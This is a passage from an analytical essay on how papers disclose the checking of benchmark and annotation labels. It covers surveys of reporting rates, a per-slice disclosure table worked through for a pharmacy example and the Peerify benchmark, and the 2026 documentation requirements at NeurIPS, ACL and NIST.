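Here $A_t$ is the set of attributes that apply to task $t$, and $R_t$ is the subset that the paper reports. Ten attributes apply to every task: recruitment, expertise, education, language proficiency, training, compensation, released guidelines, the number of annotators, the number of items, and any later filtering of the annotations. Others depend on the task. For example, agreement and adjudication don't apply to a task with a single annotator, and age, gender and three other demographic attributes apply only to subjective topics such as hate speech.

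If the pharmacy paper stated only that "one pharmacist reviewed 300 questions", it would score 5 out of 10. It would get one point for each of the two numbers and three for the word "pharmacist", which counts as recruitment, expertise and education because the coding rules infer education from expertise. Adding that the pharmacist saw every key before judging it and changed eleven of them would not raise the score, because neither fact is on the list of attributes.

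### Can a model tell what a paper reports?

Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the data from the full text of the papers. To test the extraction, twelve researchers coded 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand. At least two people coded each paper independently, and they settled their differences through discussion or with a third person. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.606 between the model and the settled labels, and 0.585 among the researchers before discussion.

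This comparison slightly favours the model, because settled labels should contain fewer errors than one person's. The model's exact agreement fell from 79.9% to 74.8% when it was compared with the individual codings from before the discussion, though alpha hardly changed (0.602). The test also left out 20 of the 61 papers first selected, because the researchers could not agree on how many tasks the papers contained or found too many tasks that were hard to code. Benchmarks assembled from several sources are likely to pose the same difficulty.

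An alpha of about 0.6 is modest agreement, for the humans as well as the model. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague descriptions in the papers. Agreement was also modest in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a hand-coded survey of how 284 papers evaluate long generated texts. On yes/no questions about what a paper contained, its contributing coders matched the lead authors' consensus 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. So the rates below are reliable enough to show broad patterns, but a difference of a few points means little.

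### What NLP papers report and omit

| Reported for the task | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Expertise, or that the task needs none | 85.9% | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 87.9% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Number of annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% | 64.8% |
| Compensation | 37.5% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| An agreement measure | 34.5% | 42.0% | 39.8% |
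| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | 24.0% |
| A way of settling disagreements | 22.6% | 24.4% | 23.9% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |

Papers usually describe the annotators in broad terms and report how much they labelled. They are much less likely to report the information that would help a reader judge the labels. For more than a third of the tasks, a reader can't tell how many people judged each item.

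The 1,061 tasks that the model coded as needing no special knowledge raise the rate for expertise to 86.5%. Among the other 1,606 tasks, the rate is 77.5%.

The rates for agreement and adjudication, by contrast, make reporting look somewhat worse than it is, because they include tasks with a single annotator, where there was nothing to compare or settle. The study gives no usable rate for agreement *values*. Its detailed results list a value as reported for over 99% of tasks, which can't be right when about 60% name no measure, and the paper describes agreement values as underreported. The 39.8% of tasks that name a measure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share that report a value.

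The sample probably makes reporting look better than it is. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation" and "manual annotation", and papers that mention annotation there may also describe it more fully. They compared their results with a random sample from the same venues. Where the two samples differed significantly, the gap averaged 5.2 percentage points, with no consistent direction.

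### Datasets and evaluations

Reporting also depends on what the annotation is for. Tasks that create a dataset or benchmark scored consistently higher on reporting than tasks in which people judge a model's output. For the judging tasks, papers more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. In a regression, the purpose of the annotation was a much better predictor than publication year of whether a paper reported any quality control.

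Reference labels fall under dataset tasks, which are better documented than evaluation tasks. But when a model drafts the labels and people check them, the check resembles an evaluation of model output, and authors may describe it as briefly as other evaluations. Evaluation tasks also outnumber dataset tasks, and their number grew sharply after 2022.

### The 2022 checklist

In 2022, the ACL venues introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting then improved, using an interrupted time series:

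$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{time} + \beta_2\,\text{post} + \beta_3\,(\text{time}\times\text{post}),$$

where "post" is 1 from 2022 onwards and 0 before. The last two terms allow for a jump in 2022 and a different slope afterwards.

Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. They shifted up modestly in 2022, but there was no evidence of a substantial immediate gain, and the trend afterwards was flatter than before. Of the three largest conferences in the sample, ACL and NAACL started well below EMNLP but caught up before 2022, and then all three levelled off. Kunilovskaya and colleagues think the checklist may have helped standardise reporting across venues, even if it did not raise scores much.

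They offer two explanations for the missing gain. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021. The average may also combine rises and falls that offset each other, and the rates in the table support this. Between the two periods, the share of tasks with released guidelines doubled and reporting of pay rose by 26 percentage points, but the number of annotators per item was reported less often and the rate for adjudication barely changed.

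A third possibility is that evaluation tasks, which are reported in less detail, pulled the average down as they became more common. This can't be the full explanation, because scores for dataset tasks and evaluation tasks flattened at about the same time.

The design can't establish whether the checklist worked, because it covers four years on either side of the change, has no comparison group of similar venues without a checklist, and includes venues that adopted it at different times. The later trend is flatter only in comparison with a straight line through the earlier years, and progress might have slowed anyway once the easiest improvements were made. The data do show that the checklist left large gaps. Four years after the change, most tasks still came without released guidelines or any mention of training.

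### Almost half of code benchmarks mention no check

Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. They found no quality check on the data for 46.0% of them. Another 45.8% had a manual check, 1.2% relied on running the code, and 6.4% used other methods, such as heuristic rules.

For the 46% that Cao and colleagues say "did not go through" a check, their coding supports only the claim that the papers did not describe one. Two people searched each paper for a description of a check and, if they found none, recorded that there was no check. Their agreement was high, with kappas of 0.76 to 0.92 across the attributes in the review, but this shows only that they could reliably tell whether a paper mentioned a check.

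The manual category is also very broad, because a paper could qualify by using a phrase such as "spot check", "expert" or "hand-curated". A team that looked briefly at 20 tasks would count the same as OpenAI, which had three engineers review each task in SWE-bench Verified.

The share of new benchmarks with a manual check rose from 40% in 2024 (84 of the review's 210) to 61% in 2025 (193 of 316).

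When the reference label is a test suite, code coverage is useful to report. It is the share of the code that the tests run, and tests with low coverage can let a wrong solution pass. Only 15.9% of the benchmarks explicitly reported code coverage.

Gaps in one paper also carry over to others, since 18% of the benchmarks supplied data to later ones. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, was used in at least 15, and one benchmark in the review combines parts of eight earlier ones. Readers can't tell from a single "yes" for a manual check which of the eight parts it covered.

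### Twelve well-known benchmarks

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) is a much smaller audit of what benchmark papers disclose about how they ran their evaluations. It scored the papers for eight AI agent benchmarks and four older static ones, such as MMLU and GSM8K, on five fields: the exact benchmark version, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each field earned 0, 0.5 or 1, and a paper's score was the average of the fields that applied.

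The agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of their runs. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on the field for surrounding software, which does not apply to static benchmarks. Without that field, their overall average would drop to 0.36, which contradicts Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that the field lowers the agent average.

These scores concern runs, and none of the five fields covers how the reference labels were made or checked. MMLU gets the full score for identifying the benchmark, although reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled from it.

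One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the scores look inconsistent. SWE-bench and AgentBench, which tests agents in eight environments, both disclosed their sampling method and the number of attempts per task but not the software that ran the open-weight models. SWE-bench got 0.5 for the model's settings because of this omission, while AgentBench got 1. Scoring them alike would raise SWE-bench's total from 0.20 to 0.30 or lower AgentBench's from 0.70 to 0.60. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the work a pilot and say the natural next step is to add a second auditor.

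### Earlier surveys

*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) found similar gaps in papers that trained classifiers on tweets. Of the 74 papers that had people create new labels, 18 (24%) did not say who the labellers were, 34 (46%) did not say whether more than one person had labelled the same item, and only 11 (15%) gave any details of how the labellers were trained. Among the 37 that described overlapping labels, 26 (70%) reported an agreement measure. These labels were for training models, where a few errors matter less than they do in a test.

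Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, used a language model to examine 4,041 papers describing datasets in two scientific journals. Their discussion states that about 41% of the papers with annotated data mention no method of validating the labels. The true share may be much higher, because the paper gives three different figures for the papers that do mention one:

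- about 59%, implied by the 41% in the discussion;
- 45.8%, in the main results;
- 30.46%, in a comparison with the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks.

The overall rate must lie between the two journals' separate rates of 39% and 9.75%, and 30.46% is the only overall figure given that does. If it is correct, about 70% of the annotated datasets have no reported validation.

Papers in the NeurIPS track named some validation more often, at 61.23%, but almost four in ten still named none. The track's organisers encourage authors to attach a structured description of their dataset, and about 91% of the papers did. These descriptions may not explain all of the difference, because machine-learning authors also have more reason to discuss annotation than, for example, hydrologists.

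### What a missing statement means

A team may check its labels without reporting it. If 54% of code benchmarks describe a check, and all those descriptions are true, the share that had one is between 54% and 100%.

Geiger and colleagues suspect that when a paper does not mention a step, the step was usually not done. Only three papers in their survey stated that labellers did not overlap, while 34 did not mention overlap, and authors rarely report what they did not do. Kunilovskaya and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion and treat missing information only as a gap in transparency. Geiger's suspicion is plausible for a laborious step such as a second round of labelling, which authors have every reason to report. It is less convincing for training or language proficiency, which authors may not have thought worth mentioning.

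Poor disclosure also does not show that a paper's findings are wrong. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), an audit of papers that use language models as judges, makes this distinction but finds that papers that reported enough to be checked tended to have more robust results. The audit suggests this is because papers that state how many items they used tend to have used more of them.

A reported check can also miss serious problems. The review of SWE-bench Verified was unusually well described, but the benchmark still contained dozens of tasks with serious flaws.

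None of these audits measures disclosure subset by subset. If the pharmacy team described its two reviews and added that the other 500 questions came from an older exam collection, the paper would count as having a manual check under the rules for code benchmarks, and as having validated its labels in the survey of scientific data papers. The NLP study would score the pharmacists' work and leave out the copied questions. A subset-by-subset audit would instead record an error count for 200 labels, a review without an error count for 300, and no check for 500.

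## What to disclose for each slice, and which reporting formats have room for it

A team can report these facts in a table with one row per slice. Each column prevents a particular misreading:

| Column | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Number of items and share of the total score | A careful check of a small slice covers most of the score |
| Label origin | The team wrote every label itself, without help from any model under test |
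| Reviewers per item and what they saw | "Reviewed" means that someone solved the item without seeing the answer |
| How the team chose which items to check | The error rate among suspicious items applies to the whole slice |
| Errors found, out of how many checked | A review took place, so the labels are right |
| Agreement, with the counts | A high kappa on one slice vouches for another |
| Record kept and who may see it | An outsider can find out how a label came about |
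| Label version | Scores under an old key and a corrected key are comparable |
| Score on the slice | The model does equally well on checked and unchecked labels |

A slice's share of the total score can differ from its share of the items. The pharmacy team's 200 audited questions make up 20% of the score if every question counts equally, but a third if a leaderboard averages the three slice scores.

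Every row should give its own label error rate, because an average can hide large differences. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* puts the document collection's overall rate at about 10.5%, but the rate is 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. The auditors also had to define the categories, because the original release did not. The entry for errors should therefore state the rules the checkers used to decide that a label was wrong.

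An empty cell is ambiguous, since the team may have found no errors or never checked for them. Entries such as "0 of 60", "not checked" and "not recorded" avoid this ambiguity.

### The table filled in for Peerify

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if a peer reviewer's claim about a scientific paper is accurate. For example, a reviewer might write that a paper has no ablation study (a test of what each component contributes) when it has a whole section on one. The model reads the manuscript and labels the claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined.

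The benchmark has 800 claims from public reviews of 84 conference submissions, and each claim has two reference labels. For the first, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the authors' reply to the reviewer and judged whether the authors accepted the claim. For the second, the same two models read the manuscript instead. When the models disagreed, a person saw both answers, without the models' names and in random order, and picked one or supplied another.

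Two smaller slices come from these 800 claims. One contains the 175 claims on which the two reference labels match, and the other contains 300 claims that two people labelled by hand. The next two tables split the nine columns between them:

| Slice | Claims | Label origin | Reviewers per item and what they saw | How the team chose the checked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal labels | 800 | Two models reading the authors' reply | One person on 320 claims, with the reply and both models' labels in view; nobody on 480 | The two models disagreed |
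| Model-judge labels | The same 800 | Two models reading the manuscript | One person on 341 claims, with the source material and both models' labels in view; nobody on 459 | The two models disagreed |
| Agreement slice | 175 of the 800 | The label that both sets share | Number of claims with a human check not stated | No separate check stated |
| Human-verified | 300 of the 800 | Consensus of two annotators | Two people; not stated whether they saw the automated label | Not stated |

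| Slice | Errors found | Agreement | Record and access | Label version | Score of o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal labels | 29 of 300 differ from the human consensus | Two models: 480 of 800 | Labels public; individual verdicts not stated | Not stated | 24.5% |
| Model-judge labels | Not stated | Two models: 459 of 800 | As above | Not stated | 44.2% |
| Agreement slice | Not stated | Two label sets: 175 of 800 | As above | Not stated | 53.6% |
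| Human-verified | No outside check stated | Two people: kappa about 0.96, counts not stated | As above | Grew from 150 claims to 300; some results still use the 150 | 26.7% |

Peerify reports no total score across these overlapping slices, so there is no share to enter. OpenAI's o4-mini, given the whole manuscript, scores 24.5% under one set of labels and 44.2% under the other on the same 800 claims. The rebuttal labels depend on a reply that the model never sees, much like the Probity questions whose evidence lay outside the excerpt. A low score on the rebuttal labels may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model reads a manuscript.

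Scores on the human-verified slice also depend on the label version. Qwen2.5-7B, with the same method of retrieving passages, scored 36.7% on the original 150 claims and 34.0% on all 300. The paper reports both figures as results on the human-verified slice, and only a footnote to one table links the 36.7% to the older version.

### Which labels the 90.3% describes

The abstract reports that "Automated labels agree with human consensus on 90.3% of audited claims", which is 271 of 300. There are two sets of automated labels, and the caption of the detailed breakdown attributes this result to the model-judge labels.

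The counts do not fit that caption. In the breakdown, 117 of the 300 automated labels are "partially supported", but only 93 of all 800 model-judge labels are. The rebuttal labels include 310 "partially supported" ones, so the 90.3% almost certainly refers to the rebuttal labels. In 20 of the 29 mismatches, one of the two labels is "partially supported", so many may be disagreements about what counts as partial support.

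The model-judge labels therefore have no error count of their own, and they could not have matched the human labels nearly as well as the rebuttal labels did. The model-judge and rebuttal labels agree on only 175 of 800 claims. If the 300 audited claims were a random sample, they would include about 66 of those 175. A model-judge label can match the human label only on those 66 claims or on the 29 where the rebuttal label differs from the human label, so the model-judge labels could match at most about 95 of the 300 human labels, or 32%.

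The model-judge labels may still be right despite this, because authors can accept a criticism that the manuscript doesn't support or reject one that it does. But a reader who applied the 90.3% to both sets would be badly misled.

It is also unclear why the human annotators agreed so closely. Their kappa of 0.96 corresponds to about nine disagreements in 300 claims, whereas the two models disagreed on 40% of the 800 claims when given the authors' replies. The annotators may have been much more consistent than the models. But if they could see the existing labels, those may have made their answers more alike, as suggestions did for Schroeder's crowdworkers. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues say that the two annotators worked independently, but they could have done so and still seen the existing labels.

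It is also unclear what the annotators read. A comparison with other datasets lists the full manuscript as the annotators' evidence. But the model judge rarely matched the labels drawn from the replies, so people who read only the manuscript would be unlikely to match them 90% of the time. The annotators probably saw the replies, the existing labels or both.

### Why a slice selected for agreement tends to be easier

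Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues present the 175 matching claims as a high-confidence subset. Selecting for agreement can remove doubtful labels, but it also removes hard questions.

Suppose half of 1,000 questions are clear and half are contested, and two labellers agree on 95% of the clear ones and 50% of the contested ones. The slice they agree on has 475 clear questions and 250 contested ones. A model that gets 95% of the clear questions and 60% of the contested ones right scores 77.5% on the full set but about 83% on the slice, even if every label is correct. If the labellers are themselves models, the slice will also over-represent questions that models tend to find easy or to misread in the same way.

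All five models in the Peerify study score higher on the 175 claims than on all 800 under the model-judge labels. GPT-5-mini, which also helped label the claims, rises from 37.9% to 51.3%. But "not determined" makes up 45% of the model-judge labels and only 19% of the 175-claim slice, so a model that rarely chooses that label would score higher on the slice even if the claims were no clearer.

Clarity may explain less of the rise than the slice's origin suggests, because the two sets of labels hardly agree more than chance would produce. Multiplying the number of times each label appears in the two sets gives the expected number of matches:

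$$\frac{217\times207 + 310\times93 + 189\times141 + 84\times359}{800} \approx 163.$$

The observed number of matches is 175, which gives a kappa of about 0.02. Most of these matches could be coincidences, so they are weak evidence that either label is right. A reader can make this calculation only because the paper reports the label counts for both sets.

### Which formats can hold facts about a slice

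Several formats have room for some of these facts. Data Cards, a template that Pushkarna and colleagues at Google published in 2022, describes a dataset for its users. BetterBench (2024) rates benchmarks against a list of good practices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines scores, benchmark descriptions and model details in one public database. Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, with an extension for responsible AI.

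| Format | What it records | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Data Cards | Number of validated data points | Each type of validation |
| BetterBench | A rating from 0 to 15 for annotation documentation | The whole benchmark |
| Evaluation Cards | Scores, and how many of 28 documentation fields have an entry | Scores by split and metric; documentation by benchmark |
| Croissant with responsible AI fields | Source datasets, annotation steps and who carried them out | The whole dataset, with free text for slices |

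Data Cards come close to what the slice table needs. The pharmacy team could enter 200 keys under blind solving and 300 under review with the key in view, and a reader could subtract these from the total to find that 500 had no validation. That result would be wrong if some questions went through both checks. The counts also don't show which questions got which check, so nobody could use them to calculate a separate score for each slice.

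A BetterBench rating can't show differences between slices. The pharmacy team might earn a good rating for describing its two reviews well, although the reviews cover only half the questions. Because the rating measures documentation, a team could also score well by thoroughly describing a weak check.

Evaluation Cards are more detailed about scores. They place each score on a path of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a split and a metric. For example, the path for GPT-5's 0.994 on "MATH" shows that the score is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported in an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. If the pharmacy team published its audited and inherited questions as separate splits, the same structure could hold a score for each.

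Reuel and colleagues measure the documentation's completeness once per benchmark, so facts about the audited split and the inherited split would go in the same fields. They use "provenance" to mean whether a model's developer or an outside party reported the score, together with the benchmark's known risks, rather than where the labels came from.

Half of the 635 benchmarks in the database have entries for at most 10.7% of the fields. Some of these gaps may come from the data collection, because many of the entries come from an automated tool, and only 211 benchmarks have a matching description from it.

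Croissant has the most room for reporting by slice, though it does not require this. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for the extension, lets a team list several activities, such as annotation and quality review, and describe the people or models behind each. The instructions mention labels that a model drafts and people then review. The pharmacy team could enter its blind audit and its open review as separate activities and name the questions each covered.

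Free text is hard for a program to compare, so the team should also add a column to the data file that names each question's slice. Any evaluator could then calculate the slice scores automatically. Croissant already describes the columns of a dataset, so it could describe this one too.

### What NeurIPS, the ACL and NIST ask for in 2026

This year NeurIPS made the responsible AI fields compulsory for new datasets in its Evaluations and Datasets track (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS asks for the labelling scheme, the instructions to annotators, quality control measures and, "where available", agreement scores. Missing answers can lead to rejection.

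The guidelines do not call for the share of labels reviewed or the number of errors found. An earlier version from NeurIPS had a field for annotations per item, which would have suited the pharmacy benchmark badly because that number varies by slice. The final version calls for a description of the annotation instead, so a team can explain the differences if it chooses to.

Teams must also name their source datasets. The NeurIPS call for papers requires a benchmark that collects several datasets to ensure that each one meets the same rules, including having its own Croissant file. Slices that are separate datasets therefore get separate documentation, but the reviewed and unreviewed halves of a single file do not.

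NeurIPS is stricter about missing entries than about weak ones. Reviewers receive an automated report on whether the fields are present, and NeurIPS tells them to judge the content themselves. Empty or placeholder text can get a submission rejected without full review. The reviewers' mandatory checks cover biases, limits, intended use and sensitive information, but not how the team checked its labels.

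The ACL conferences use ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. Its five questions on human annotators cover instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics review and demographics, but not agreement, adjudication or the share of labels that people reviewed.

Other questions are about citing the creators of reused data, stating its version and giving the number of examples in each split. The pharmacy team could answer every question truthfully and name the old exam collection without mentioning that nobody had checked its answer keys. Authors may also answer "no" if they give a reason.

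ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and later conferences. If the checklist added a question about label checks, readers could therefore see the answer for each accepted paper.

Government guidance is voluntary. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. It covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals and qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. An evaluator following the draft could ask for a slice table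 when choosing a benchmark.

Later international guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, the two stages at which label checks matter most. Facts about each slice may fit better in the documentation standard outlined in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), which is to include templates for describing datasets.

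### How the reported results should change

A slice table in an appendix does little good if the abstract still describes every label as "expert-validated". Suppose a model matches the key on 900 of the 1,000 pharmacy questions:

| Where | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Results sentence | The model answers 90% of 1,000 expert-validated questions correctly. | The model matches the key on 188 of 200 audited questions, 276 of 300 that one pharmacist reviewed with the key in view, and 436 of 500 with unchecked keys from an older collection. |
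| Abstract | We present 1,000 pharmacy questions with expert-validated answers. | We present 1,000 pharmacy questions. Outside pharmacists audited 200 keys, another pharmacist reviewed 300, and 500 come unchecked from an older collection. |
| Leaderboard entry | 90.0% | 90.0% (audited 94.0%, reviewed 92.0%, unchecked 87.2%; key version 2) |

The new results sentence also replaces "answers correctly" with "matches the key", which is all the team has measured on the unchecked questions.

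An abstract may have room for only one fact about the labels. The best choice is usually the weakest guarantee that covers a large part of the score, since readers are least likely to guess it. For the pharmacy benchmark, that means disclosing that 500 keys were unchecked rather than that 200 were audited.

Peerify's abstract would need only a small change to the sentence about the 90.3%, which could read: "Labels drawn from authors' replies match the consensus of two annotators on 271 of 300 claims; we report no such check for labels drawn from the manuscripts." If the team has also checked the manuscript labels, it could replace the last clause with that count.

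Leaderboards should also show when the ranking of models depends on the slice. If one model leads on the audited questions and another on the unchecked ones, the total score hides this difference, which may come from wrong answer keys. A leaderboard can rank by total score by default and let users sort by any slice. It can also mark leads small enough that label errors within the known range could reverse them.

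### Leaked answers, exposed annotators, cost and false authority

Publishing every question with its answer and the reasons for it would let developers train on the test, deliberately or by accident. This is a good reason to withhold an item-level record, but not to withhold the slice table, which contains no answers.

A team can publish a hash of the record immediately and the record itself when it retires the benchmark, so that readers can confirm nobody changed it. Until the record is public, outside auditors could work under controlled access, as AuditRepairBench arranges for its full data. NeurIPS permits restricted access in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST is going further, with a new evaluation programme that keeps test data from models before they are evaluated.

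Publishing individual votes can embarrass annotators, especially those who were often overruled. Giving each annotator a consistent pseudonym protects their name without making the votes less useful. lexEN's initials serve the same purpose, though they conceal less.

Pseudonyms offer little protection when there are only a few annotators. If a paper thanks two pharmacists by name and gives their ages and countries, readers can easily match each pseudonym to a person. Researchers should get the annotators' consent before release, and they can report demographics for the whole group and leave out comments that identify someone.

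The items themselves may also contain personal data. The RVL-CDIP audit found such data in 15,956 documents and replaced it with invented but plausible details before release. In a test on 445 résumés, the replacement changed none of a classifier's predictions, so protecting privacy need not make the benchmark less useful.

Filling in most of the slice table takes almost no work, because the team already knows the answers. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues could probably fill in many of the cells marked "not stated" from their files in an afternoon. A full record with written reasons takes more work, so a small team could keep one for a random subset of each slice. It should draw that subset after labelling is finished, since annotators may take more care with items they know will be public.

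The worry that a disclosure form carries undue authority is harder to answer. A completed form looks official, but a validator that checks only whether every field is filled in hasn't tested whether the entries are true. A single rating makes this worse by turning a description into a grade. Evaluation Cards avoid grades and pass marks, and show readers which fields are empty.

Some errors in a form are easy to catch with arithmetic. Comparing two totals revealed Peerify's misattributed 90.3%. The paper also lists 341 disagreements over the model-judge labels but only 340 outcomes. A conference could run such checks automatically and also test whether the slice scores average to the reported total.

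Someone outside the team has to draw a random sample from each slice and judge the items without seeing the existing labels, because arithmetic can't establish whether a label is right. The table can then list the reviewer's name and error counts separately from the team's own.
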